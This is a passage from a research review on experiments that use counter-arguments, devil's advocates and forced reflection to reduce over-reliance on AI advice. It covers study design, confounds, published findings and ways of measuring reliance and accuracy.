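| Against the AI's answer | "The AI suggests metastatic carcinoma. But the eye had been blind for years before the pain began, so the disease may have started there." |
| Against the radiologist's answer | "You answered lymphoma. But many separate masses in the liver are more often a cancer that has spread from another organ." |
| Both sides | "For metastatic carcinoma: it often spreads to the liver and spine. Against it: the eye had been blind for years before the pain began." |

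The argument against the AI's answer points towards melanoma. The argument against lymphoma is sound, but it may lead the radiologist to the AI's wrong answer. When participants disagree with the AI, an objection to its answer generally encourages them to keep their own answer, while an objection to theirs encourages them to switch. Researchers who mainly want to reduce over-reliance should therefore argue against the AI. Arguing against the participant is better suited to reducing under-reliance.

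A text that presents both sides favours neither answer, but it takes longer to read. Koriat and colleagues' results also suggest that people may use the opposing reason only to qualify the supporting one. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several AI roles in a task where participants sorted news items into three categories. As an "Analyzer", the AI highlighted words for and against every category. As a "Devil's Advocate", it highlighted words that counted against the participant's first choice, even when it agreed with that choice. It did not recommend an answer in either role. A comparison with the ordinary "Recommender" therefore measures the effect of replacing advice with counter-evidence. To measure the effect of adding a counter-argument to advice, the counter-argued group has to see the advice as well.

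A counter-argument can also address the reasons behind an answer. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) built a system that asks people for their reasons in a house-price task and looks for gaps, unreliable evidence and contradictions. They compare nine approaches to reflection, including their own, and only four ask people to state their reasons. If the counter-argued group has to state reasons, the AI-assisted group should too, because writing them out may change a decision before anyone objects to it. In the position paper *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) propose, but have not tested, using a language model to challenge the explanation an AI gives, for example by pointing out that another method of explaining the same prediction emphasizes a different factor.

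#### When objections do more harm than good

Most objections to a good AI are objections to right answers. Suppose that participants would otherwise accept all of the AI's answers to a set of two-choice questions, and that the AI is right on a share p of them. If the objection makes people abandon right answers at rate r and wrong ones at rate w, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × w − p × r.

The objection raises accuracy only if w/r is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the AI's accuracy and w and r are the shares of its wrong and right answers that objections overturn. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, objections have to overturn wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones. If they overturn 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, over-reliance falls by almost a third, but accuracy drops by 2 percentage points. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the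 ratio has to exceed 19.

The same formula applies to objections to the participant's own first answer, with p as the accuracy of those answers. If 60% of first answers are right, the ratio only has to exceed 1.5. With more than two possible answers, the ratio has to be higher, since someone who abandons a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

### Who writes the argument

Participants can write the objection themselves, as in most of the psychological studies. This gives them no new information, so any improvement comes from using their own knowledge better. But people find it difficult. When Koriat and colleagues asked 66 volunteers for opposing reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The car experts produced an average of 2.67 arguments against the high price but only 1.33 against the low price, which was closer to what they thought the car was worth. People who are confident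 in a wrong answer may also struggle to find arguments against it.

Experts or a language model can supply stronger objections, but these may contain facts that the participant had missed. New facts are welcome in a hospital, where the only goal is better diagnoses, but they confound a study of whether considering the opposite improves thinking, because any improvement could come from the facts instead.

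Arguing against the AI's stored answer takes one text per case, while arguing against the participant's answer takes one for every answer a participant might give. With 20 cases and five possible diagnoses each, researchers have to prepare 100 texts instead of 20. If participants can write any diagnosis they like, a model has to write the counter-argument during the session, and researchers can't check it beforehand.

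### When the argument appears

Showing the objection only when the participant and the AI disagree avoids pointless objections to answers that are probably right, but it also reveals the AI's answer to participants who can't otherwise see it. Suppose that people are right on 70% of two-choice questions and the AI on 80%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 38% of the questions, and the participant will be right on only 37% of those. A participant who switches whenever an objection appears will therefore match the AI's score of 80%, a gain of 10 points, without reading the arguments.

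Showing an objection on every case prevents this. The leak also disappears if participants can already see the AI's answer and compare it with their own. Ma and colleagues' Devil's Advocate showed an objection every time, but it also marked the alternative most worth considering, which could still hint at the AI's answer. Participants may also learn to click past objections that appear on every case.

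An argument against the AI's answer, unlike one against the participant's own, can come before the participant chooses. The order may matter less than it seems. Koriat and colleagues asked another 44 people to write a reason for each of the two alternatives before choosing, and their calibration did not improve, just as it had not when people chose first. However, they may have chosen silently before writing. Whether or not the order matters, it should be the same for the AI-assisted and counter-argued groups.

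### Whether to require a reply

Participants who only have to read an objection can skip it. Requiring a written reply makes skipping harder, but it takes time. Suh and colleagues suggest having users "defend" their decisions before finalizing them. That wording calls for caution because, in Nemeth's results, people who faced a devil's advocate were already inclined to think of arguments for their own side, and asking them for a defence encourages more of the same. A more neutral instruction would be: "Write down the strongest point in this objection, and say whether it changes your answer." If the counter-argued group has to write something, a comparison group should write something of similar length.

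### Confounds and controls

People who receive a counter-argument also read more, spend longer on the case and look at it again. Any of these could improve their answers even if the disagreement itself has no effect.

| What else changes | Control |
|---|---|
| More text and information | A supporting text of equal length |
| More attention to the case | A second look without an argument |
| More time | An equal delay |
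| A hint that the answer is wrong | An objection to every answer, with a warning that this will happen |
| Knowledge of the AI's view | An objection on every case, whether or not the AI agrees |
| Better arguments for true answers than for false ones | Arguments written and rated in advance |

Few studies have the resources to run a separate group for each row. The supporting text is the best choice when resources are limited, because people who read it also spend extra time and look at the case again. The supporting text and the objection should mention the same facts and draw different conclusions from them, since texts of equal length can still contain different information. If only the objection mentions that the eye had been blind for years, it may help simply by drawing attention to that fact.

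A supporting text may also increase reliance on the AI, as written reasons sometimes do. Suppose 40% of people follow wrong advice when they see it alone, 50% when they also read a supporting text and 35% when they also read a counter-argument. The two groups that read a text differ by 15 points, but the counter-argument accounts for only 5 of them. The study therefore still needs the ordinary AI-assisted group.

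To control for attention alone, researchers can show the case again and let people revise their answers. To control for time, they can keep the case on the screen for as long as pilot participants took to read the objection. This delay is easy to add, but it is a weaker control than the supporting text because participants may spend it looking at their phones. The physicians who spent longer on each case when they had GPT-4 show why some control for time is necessary.

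#### The hint in an objection

In ordinary life, people rarely ask "What speaks against your answer?" unless they doubt it. Mussweiler and colleagues considered a related explanation of their result. A mechanic might have given a high estimate out of politeness to a customer who thought the car was valuable, and a request for objections would then have made a lower one acceptable. They argue against this partly because the request also reduced the effect of the low figure, where politeness should not have mattered.

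However, the experimenter gave the experts another hint by saying, before the question, that a friend thought the price was too high (or too low). That opinion alone, without the request for arguments, could have shifted their estimates. In the second study, the students heard no friend's opinion and believed that the anchors were random, yet the arguments they listed still influenced them.

Researchers can weaken the hint by telling participants that every answer, right or wrong, will get an objection, and by including a practice case where the objection is mistaken. They can also measure the hint's effect with a group that sees only a bare challenge, such as "Some people would disagree with this answer. Do you want to change it?" If a bare challenge changes as many answers as a full argument, the argument's content probably isn't persuading people.

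#### Arguments for the true and the false side

A model may argue better for a true answer than for a false one. More facts support the true answer, and the model sometimes abandons a false position, as GPT-5 did over the sourdough starter. Participants could then improve by noticing which argument is stronger, without thinking any harder about the case.

To prevent this, researchers can have the objections written in advance, ask experts who don't know the correct answer to rate how convincing each one is, and then choose equally convincing objections to right and wrong answers. Matching the objections makes for a fair test of whether considering the opposite helps people use what they know, but it also removes the main reason a real system would work. By the formula above, objections raise accuracy only if they are more persuasive against wrong answers, at least when the AI is right more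 than half of the time. A hospital testing a product should therefore leave the objections as the product generates them, and report the ratings so readers can see how much the two kinds of objection differ.

### The two-by-two design

Three conditions can't show whether a counter-argument helps people handle AI advice or improves their judgment even without advice, because no group gets a counter-argument alone. Adding that group produces a two-by-two design, in which researchers vary the advice and the counter-argument independently. In research on business strategy, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) had a structure similar to the three-condition design. It compared expert advice, a devil's advocate and a control group, along with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also offers a counter-proposal.

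If U is the unaided score, A the score with advice only, C the score with a counter-argument only and B the score with both, then

interaction = (B − A) − (C − U).

The interaction is the benefit of the counter-argument for people with AI minus its benefit for people without AI. It is the coefficient of the product term in a regression of the score on advice, counter-argument and their product, where advice and counter-argument are each coded as 0 or 1. The invented results below show what the interaction adds.

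| Group | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided (U) | 60% | 60% |
| Advice only (A) | 66% | 66% |
| Advice and counter-argument (B) | 70% | 70% |
| Counter-argument only (C) | 64% | 60% |
| Interaction | 0 points | 4 points |

At Hospital 1, the counter-argument adds 4 points with or without AI, so it is a general aid to diagnosis that the hospital could use without buying the AI. At Hospital 2, it helps only people who have the AI's advice, as one would expect if it reduces over-reliance. The two hospitals would look identical in an experiment with only three conditions. A negative interaction, where the counter-argument helps less with AI than without it, would suggest that the advice and the counter-argument partly do the same job, for instance by drawing attention to the same facts.

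The fourth group has no AI answer to argue against, so the cleanest design has every participant give a first answer and directs the counter-arguments at that. If a language model writes the counter-arguments, the fourth group still gets help from AI. Having participants write their own avoids this problem.

The car study was also a two-by-two experiment, with a high or low anchor in place of advice or no advice:

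| Experimenter's figure | No arguments requested | Arguments against the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |

The interaction is 347 − 1,043 = −696 marks, so the request for arguments removed about two thirds of the anchor's effect. But the arguments always pointed away from the anchor, so they would have narrowed the gap even if they had only pushed estimates up or down, without making the experts less sensitive to the anchor. In the student study, where arguments could point either way, they did shift estimates in this way, and the anchor's effect did not change significantly. With 31 students, however, the study could have missed a moderate change.

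The same ambiguity arises with AI advice. A counter-argument can reduce over-reliance by helping people tell good advice from bad, or simply by making them less willing to follow the AI, which also increases under-reliance. Researchers should therefore calculate its effect separately for right and wrong advice.

Researchers also have to decide in advance how to measure the interaction between AI and the counter-argument. Suppose that a counter-argument raises accuracy from 60% to 70% without AI and from 90% to 95% with it. In percentage points, the counter-argument helps people with AI half as much as people without it. In odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), it helps people with AI more, multiplying their odds by 2.1 compared with 1.6 for people without AI. Percentage points are usually the better choice for a hospital because they correspond to the number of patients who get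 the right diagnosis.

### Checking that participants considered the argument

If a counter-argument has no effect, participants may have ignored it. Researchers can identify people who skipped it by measuring reading time and asking what it said. They should ask after the final answer, so that the question doesn't prompt extra thought. Logging copy and paste helps show whether a chatbot wrote the replies.

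Replies and lists of thoughts reveal more. Nemeth and her colleagues had participants list their thoughts after the discussion. Coders recorded whether each thought was the participant's own or a paraphrase, and whether the thinking favoured the participant's position or considered both sides. This coding showed that the devil's advocate had led people to defend their own positions. Sanna and colleagues asked people for ten thoughts, counted how many they listed (8.8 on average), and had them rate the difficulty of the task. The ratings made the backfire much easier to explain.

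Even someone who writes down a good objection may give it no weight. In another experiment, Koriat and colleagues had people list every reason for and against both answers and rate the strength of each. Confidence rose with the strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56) but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it (0.00). A more demanding check is to vary the quality of the objections at random, using the ratings collected in advance. People who weigh the arguments should change their answers more often after strong objections than after weak ones. If weak objections change answers just as often, participants are probably responding to the fact that someone objected.

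Like suspected chatbot users, people who fail these checks should stay in the main analysis, because removing them would leave only the more careful participants in the counter-argued group. Koriat and colleagues excluded the 11 people who had written the wrong kind of reason, but the improvement in calibration was still significant when they repeated the analysis with those people included.

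## What experiments with counter-arguments and forced reflection have found

Researchers have tried many ways of making people question AI advice, from a 30-second wait to a chatbot that argues with them. Most often, people then follow both wrong and right advice less, and their overall accuracy hardly changes. Very few of the experiments compared a counter-argument with both ordinary AI advice and no AI.

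### Making people think before they accept advice

The best-known early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), used a task that needs no training. Its 199 participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions. In 75% of the meals it identified the right ingredient to remove, and in the rest it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates.

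Each participant worked under two of several conditions. In the unaided condition, people saw only the photograph. In two AI-assisted conditions, they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of these also warned them when the AI was unsure. In three cognitive forcing conditions, they had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three conditions did not differ significantly from one another. The table gives the percentage of meals for which people chose the right ingredient to remove.

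| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On the meals where the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 41 percentage points when they saw its suggestion right away. Forced reflection recovered only 19 of those points.

Forcing also made almost no difference over all meals. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so a 19-point gain on those would have raised the total by nearly 5 points by itself, but it rose by only 1. This implies that people in the forcing conditions did about 5 points worse when the AI was right (67% compared with 72%). The calculation is rough because the published percentages are adjusted averages, but it suggests that comparing only the wrong suggestions misses a drawback of forcing.

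More recent experiments have given people something specific to think about. Many AI tools now show a plan that lists the steps they will follow to carry out a request. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. GPT-4o wrote the plans, and the researchers had it put an error, such as a missing step, into three of them. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

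People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the what-if question (corrected p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than none, although the researchers conclude that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing over-reliance.

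A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, conflicts with the raw figures. The assumptions group judged the AI's work most accurately in the raw figures, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of judging correctly were less than half those of the control group. Faulty work was also easier to judge than sound work in the adjusted analysis, although the raw figures show the opposite. Both reversals would occur if the adjusted analysis had predicted wrong judgments instead of right ones. Neither version is safe to rely on until the researchers explain the conflict.

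A chatbot can also encourage reflection by declining to give an answer. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies behavioural research to policy, tested this on 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. One group had no chatbot, and a second could choose whether to consult one. Two more groups had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The chatbot gave ordinary advice to one of these groups and told the other to think about their own reasons and preferences.

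The scenarios triggered well-known biases. In one, a taxi driver can take a route on which 11% of drivers arrive late or one on which 15% do. The driver took the better route last time, and participants learned either that the trip went smoothly or that the passenger missed a flight. Without a chatbot, learning of the missed flight raised the share of people choosing the worse route by 32 percentage points. With ordinary chatbot advice, the increase was only 10 points, significantly smaller than with the reflective chatbot. Ordinary advice also made people less likely to stick with a meeting room just because they had paid for it, while the reflective chatbot made no significant difference.

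Good advice can therefore reduce a bias more than encouragement to reflect does. But in a scenario about magazine subscriptions, the ordinary chatbot's bad advice increased the bias, because it recommended the option that the seller's trick was designed to promote. The reflective chatbot did best on a pair of moral dilemmas, where it made people's two answers more consistent, but only when the dilemmas came in one of the two possible orders.

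These comparisons have a serious weakness because the groups, though alike when the researchers assigned them, probably differed by the end. Of the people who started without a chatbot, 94% finished the study attentively, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those with the reflective one. People who had used chatbots before made up 42% of the finishers in the unaided group and 50% in the reflective group.

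### Arguing against the participant

Unlike those experiments, Ma and colleagues' experiment on sorting news items gave people a case against an answer. The 140 participants classified 20 items as business, entertainment or politics, answering once before and once after the AI's help. In a pilot, people had classified about 80% of items correctly without help. The model was right on 90% of the items in half of the conditions and on 65% in the other half, and the researchers told participants how accurate their model was.

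With the 90% model, people who saw ordinary recommendations were significantly more accurate than people who saw the devil's advocate, which highlighted words that counted against their first answer. With the 65% model, people who saw evidence for and against every category were the most accurate, and the difference between them and the devil's advocate group was also significant.

One reason is that it objected to every first answer, even though most of those answers were probably right. It also withheld the AI's recommendation, so its users lost most of the benefit of a good model.

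The researchers conclude that the devil's advocate reduces over-reliance and increases under-reliance whatever the AI's accuracy. The evidence is better for the weaker model, where the devil's advocate led to significantly less over-reliance than ordinary recommendations did. The stronger model was wrong on only two of the 20 news items, so every figure for over-reliance on it depends on how people responded to those two.

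Tian and colleagues came closer to the three-condition design in their experiment with 402 people. Participants used eight facts about a house to judge whether it had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group of 104 had no AI. A group of 97 saw the recommendation of a model that was right in 80% of cases, and another 97 saw evidence for and against each price range. The remaining 104 talked with a system that criticized their reasons. For example, if someone had ignored the quality of the kitchen, the system might ask how considering it would change their confidence. It then showed how much the model's confidence would change, alongside figures from past sales.

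| | Saw the recommendation | Had their reasons criticized |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 20% | 28% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 41% | 24% |

All three differences were statistically significant, but only the groups that saw the recommendation or the evidence were significantly more accurate than the group without AI. The group whose reasons the system criticized was not significantly better or worse than any other group.

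Reducing over-reliance did not improve overall accuracy because the model was right in eight cases out of ten. In those cases, the rise in under-reliance lowered overall accuracy by about 6 points. The fall in over-reliance affected only the other two cases in ten and could raise overall accuracy by at most 2.5 points, or less if some people who avoided the AI's wrong answer chose another wrong one.

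The group that received criticism never saw the AI's answer, which could explain some of the drop in agreement, but probably not all of it. People who saw evidence for each price range didn't see the AI's answer either, and they still switched to it in 39% of the cases where they had first disagreed. The criticism therefore seems to have made people hold on to their own answers, even though it was meant to expose flaws in them.

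### Arguing against the AI

The best evidence that a counter-argument can improve decisions comes from an experiment with groups. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) divided 350 people into 120 groups, most with three members, to predict whether defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone, then saw an AI's prediction and discussed the case with the others in a text chat. Each group then decided by majority.

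In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5, a language model much weaker than current ones, joined the chat as a devil's advocate. It argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority's first opinion. The static version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing after that. The interactive version replied to members during the discussion, but only to messages that supported the position it had to oppose.

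Groups with the interactive advocate that argued against the AI were more accurate than groups without an advocate, by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269 standard deviations). They were not significantly less likely to follow the AI's advice when it was right. Groups with the static advocate against the AI seemed to follow right advice slightly more often, though this could be chance (p = 0.06). Neither result fits the idea that objections simply make people distrust an AI. Advocates that argued against the majority had no significant effect.

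The interactive advocate's selectiveness may have helped. It gave members who already doubted the AI no further reason to doubt it, whereas the devil's advocate in Ma and colleagues' experiment challenged everyone. Discussions with the interactive advocate were also much longer, by about 200 words, so part of the benefit could have come from spending more time on the case. A chatbot that asked neutral questions would have been a useful control.

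The size of the benefit is uncertain, and there may not have been one. The lower end of the confidence interval is barely above zero. The researchers compared four kinds of advocate with the control group, and even if none of them worked, there was an almost one-in-five chance that at least one would appear to affect accuracy at the usual 5% threshold. A devil's advocate is supposed to make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but none of the four did so significantly.

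The AI was also unusually inaccurate. The researchers had trained it without data on Black defendants with few earlier crimes, and it was right on only about 56% of the cases that the groups discussed, so objections to its advice were justified almost half of the time. To improve accuracy with such an AI, objections need to overturn wrong advice at only 1.3 times the rate at which they overturn right advice, compared with four times for the model in the house-price experiment.

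### Advisors that disagree

A second advisor can provide an opposing case without anyone playing a role. Lu and colleagues found that with a second opinion, people over-relied on the AI less but under-relied on it more. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. In their main study, 260 people each judged 50 cases of one of three kinds, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each AI was right 70% of the time and gave its reasons in a short text written by GPT-4o. Before seeing any advice, participants gave their own answers, which were right 64% of the time.

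When three AIs split two to one, participants read reasons for both answers, as in a debate, although the AIs did not reply to one another. Depending on the task, participants who had first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 56% to 84% of the time when all three AIs agreed, and 28% to 44% of the time when one dissented.

Advice from three AIs led to more accurate decisions than advice from one on the income task (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and the dating task, but not on the reoffending task. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one on any task. When the five AIs split three to two, their advice did not improve people's first answers, and some participants said that disagreement had confused them. An opposing view seems to help little when people cannot tell which side is stronger.

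The dissent came from actual disagreements among the AIs, not from random assignment. The AIs presumably disagreed more often on hard cases, where the majority was less reliable, so people were partly right to be more careful when an AI dissented. To isolate the effect of dissent, researchers would have to show some participants a unanimous panel and others a split panel on the same case.

Experiments in which AIs argue for opposite sides have produced more hopeful results. Carro, Mester and colleagues found that people became more accurate after hearing a debate but not after hearing a single advocate. But the debate group had started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only 9 points higher than the single-advocate group. The two-sided arguments that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested helped only on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, much as forced reflection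 did in the experiment with meals.

### Whether people judge advice better or just follow it less

The experiments are hard to combine because their conditions differ so much:

| Experiment | People | AI accuracy | Unaided | AI-assisted | Counter-argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 | 75% | Yes | Yes | No, forced thinking |
| Ma and colleagues | 140 | 65% or 90% | First answers only | Yes | Yes, but without the AI's advice |
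| Chiang and colleagues | 350, in 120 groups | About 56% | First answers only | Yes | Yes |
| BIT | 3,793 | Not scored | Yes | Yes | No, prompts to reflect |
| Tian and colleagues | 402 | 80% | Yes | Yes | Criticism of reasons, without the AI's advice |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 214 | 2 of 5 plans sound | No | Yes | No, questions about the plan |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | 348 | 70% | First answers only | Yes | Only when the AIs disagreed |

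None of these experiments has all three separate groups: one working unaided, one given ordinary advice, and one given the same advice plus an argument against it. The results therefore can't show both how much a counter-argument adds to ordinary advice and whether the whole procedure beats working alone.

Three of the experiments have figures that allow a rough test of whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong. The table shows the odds of following advice, meaning the number of times people follow it for each time they reject it. These odds should fall by about the same proportion for right and wrong advice if a procedure only made people more reluctant to follow advice, but much more for wrong advice if it made them better judges. The panel figures compare unanimous panels with panels that had one dissenter, and cover only cases where the participant had first disagreed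 with the majority.

| | Follow right advice | Fall in odds | Follow wrong advice | Fall in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, cognitive forcing | 72% → 67% | 21% | 64% → 48% | 48% |
| House prices, criticism of reasons | 79.8% → 71.9% | 35% | 67.0% → 54.3% | 41% |
| Income, one AI dissents | 90% → 46% | 91% | 79% → 40% | 82% |
| Reoffending, one AI dissents | 54% → 31% | 62% | 58% → 25% | 76% |
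| Dating, one AI dissents | 59% → 37% | 59% | 68% → 35% | 75% |

In the house-price task, people seem to have become more reluctant to follow advice in general, because their reliance on right and wrong advice fell by similar amounts. The same seems true of the income task, where the odds of following advice fell slightly more when it was right. On reoffending and dating, people were a little better at telling right advice from wrong when one AI dissented, but they had been very bad at it when the AIs were unanimous. They gave up a right answer for unanimous wrong advice more often than they gave up a wrong answer for unanimous right advice.

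In the experiment with meals, by contrast, forced reflection reduced the odds of following wrong suggestions more than twice as much as the odds of following right ones. A likely reason is that participants could check the advice. If the AI overlooked the bread or the rice, they could spot the mistake by looking at the photograph again. Nobody can check a prediction of reoffending this way, because a defendant's record doesn't show what the person will do. If this explanation is right, counter-arguments and forced reflection should work best where the evidence on the screen is enough to answer the question, as in some scans and most arithmetic, and worst in forecasting. Researchers could test this by including both kinds of case in one experiment.

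Counter-arguments therefore do more than make people less willing to follow advice, but that reluctance accounts for much of what these experiments found. Reluctance alone can improve accuracy if the AI is wrong often enough. Suppose that criticism changed people's behaviour as it did in the house-price experiment, whatever the AI's accuracy, and that everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one. Criticism would then raise people's accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 62% of the time. This may be why the clearest benefit of a counter-argument appeared with an AI that was right 56% of the time, and why ordinary recommendations worked better with one that was right 90% of the time.

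### Who benefits

People differ in how much they enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants by this trait and concluded that forcing helped the high group more than the low group. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who identified the right ingredient to remove from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. This difference in improvement is small, but it was clearer for the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement. Accuracy on the whole task when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, where the change was not significant.

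A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not establish that the effect differs between the groups. Whether or not need for cognition changed the effect of forcing, it mattered much more for overall performance. Across all meals, people with a high need for cognition identified the right ingredient over 20 percentage points more often than the others, with or without forcing.

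In the house-price experiment, criticism significantly reduced over-reliance only among people who knew something about the housing market, people who were very familiar with AI, and people with at least a bachelor's degree. People who knew the market may have understood the criticism better, since it dealt with single features of a house and changes in probability. Those who called themselves very familiar with AI relied heavily on wrong recommendations and were less accurate than other participants even without AI, so the criticism seems to have helped them catch up.

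These findings are good reasons to measure such traits, but they are weak evidence about who should get a counter-argument. Tian and colleagues examined five traits and many outcomes, so some differences would appear by chance. Only 93 people were very familiar with AI, or about 23 in each condition. The traits were also self-reported, except for the score on a short reasoning test.

### Effort and liking

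After the house-price experiment, 75 of the 102 people whose reasons the system had criticized said they would prefer a direct recommendation, and 22 preferred the criticism. Some who disliked the criticism said it gave them too much information or made them doubt themselves. The 102 participants rated the task as more mentally demanding than people without AI did, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3. They had not tried the version with direct recommendations, so they could only imagine whether they would like it better. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, people were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate whether the AI was good or bad.

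Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their comparisons of conditions only partly support this, because people found the forcing designs more complex but did not like or trust them significantly less. The main evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. This correlation could arise because trusting people both enjoy using an AI and follow its mistakes.

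Users' ratings are also a poor guide to which safeguards work, so a company that relied on them could easily choose the wrong one. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the groups that debated with an interactive advocate arguing against the AI were the most accurate, but their members thought they had performed worst. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people in the control group did (3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.4). In the experiment on plans, participants found the what-if question more helpful than the question about assumptions, although people who answered the what-if question accepted more faulty work than any other group.

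The effort a safeguard requires also matters because people outside the laboratory are not paid to complete it. The people who abandoned BIT's experiment had agreed to a short survey, and the reflective chatbot lengthened it from a median of 6 minutes to almost 10. Participants spent much of the extra time waiting for the chatbot's replies. If a third of users would skip or switch off a safeguard at work, its effect on those who complete it overstates what an employer would gain.

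### Small groups and few mistakes

Many of these results come from small samples. Ma and colleagues had just over 20 people in each of their six conditions and name this as their main limitation. Chiang and colleagues had 350 participants, but these were divided into groups, with between 17 and 28 groups in each condition. Because members of a group influence one another, the experiment provides much less information than one with 350 people deciding alone. Tsuchiya and Baba had between 26 and 32 people for each combination of task and panel size.

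Even the larger experiments tested each person on only a few pieces of wrong advice. In the house-price experiment, each person saw two wrong answers from the AI, so an individual's over-reliance could only be measured as 0%, 50% or 100%. Each person saw three wrong suggestions per condition in the meal experiment and three faulty plans in the experiment on plans.

The estimates from the house-price experiment are too uncertain to show whether accuracy would rise or fall overall. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 22 percentage points for the fall in over-reliance and about 3 to 13 for the rise in under-reliance. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, accuracy would rise by up to 2 points at the most favourable ends of both ranges and fall by about 10 at the least favourable ends.

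## Measuring accuracy, reliance, confidence and cost

In the house-price experiment, criticism made people follow wrong advice less often but also reject correct advice more often. Whether that is an improvement depends on the measure. A hypothetical study shows how much results can differ between the usual measures.

Suppose participants make 1,000 decisions in an AI-assisted condition and 1,000 in a counter-argued one, with two possible answers per case. In both conditions, participants answer, see the AI's advice and answer again. The counter-argued group also reads an objection to the AI's answer on every case. In each group, participants' first answers are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. The first answer and the AI's answer are both right in 560 cases, only the first answer is right in 140, only the AI's is right in 240 and neither is right in 60. The two answers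 therefore differ in 380 cases.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | AI-assisted | Counter-argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 560 | 532 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 70 | 112 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 70 | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 168 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | 120 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 48 |

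The calculations below treat these counts as exact. In a real study of this size, some of the differences could be chance.

### Accuracy, agreement and switching

Accuracy ignores how people reached their answers:

accuracy = right final answers / all decisions.

The AI-assisted group is right in 798 cases (79.8%) and the counter-argument group in 776 (77.6%), so the counter-arguments lower accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

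Two other common measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines, describe how often people side with the AI:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all decisions

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / decisions where the first answer differed from the AI's.

Agreement with the AI is 85.8% in the AI-assisted group and 72.8% in the counter-argued group. The switch fractions are 62.6% (238 of 380) and 38.9% (148 of 380). Neither measure uses the ground truth, so they can't show whether people were right to side with the AI.

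Another weakness of measuring agreement is that it counts people who already had the same answer as the AI. On the reoffending task, Tsuchiya and Baba found that people agreed with the majority of five AIs 85% of the time and with a single AI 80% of the time. No other measure of reliance rose significantly, so they did not conclude that people relied more on five AIs than on one.

### Different definitions of over-reliance

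*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that used people's behaviour to measure whether they relied on AI appropriately. It finds three views of what appropriate reliance means.

Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final answer:

over-reliance = final answers that match wrong advice / cases with wrong advice

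under-reliance = final answers that reject right advice / cases with right advice.

By this definition, the objections reduce over-reliance from 65% (130 of 200) to 38% (76 of 200) and raise under-reliance from 9% (72 of 800) to 18.5% (148 of 800).

Another ten studies used the appropriateness view, which counts only cases where the first answer and the advice differ. By this narrower definition, which von Felten and colleagues also use, over-reliance falls from 50% (70 of 140) to 20% (28 of 140). It excludes the 60 cases in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's wrong answer.

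The other two studies took the dominance view, which classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the final decision. It provides a label for all eight rows of the table, but the labels can be confusing. For example, switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one is called "beneficial over-reliance".

An appendix to the review contains another formula, which counts the same 70 abandoned right answers as the appropriateness view but divides them by all 380 disagreements, giving 18%. The same behaviour by the AI-assisted group therefore counts as 65%, 50% or 18% over-reliance, depending on the formula.

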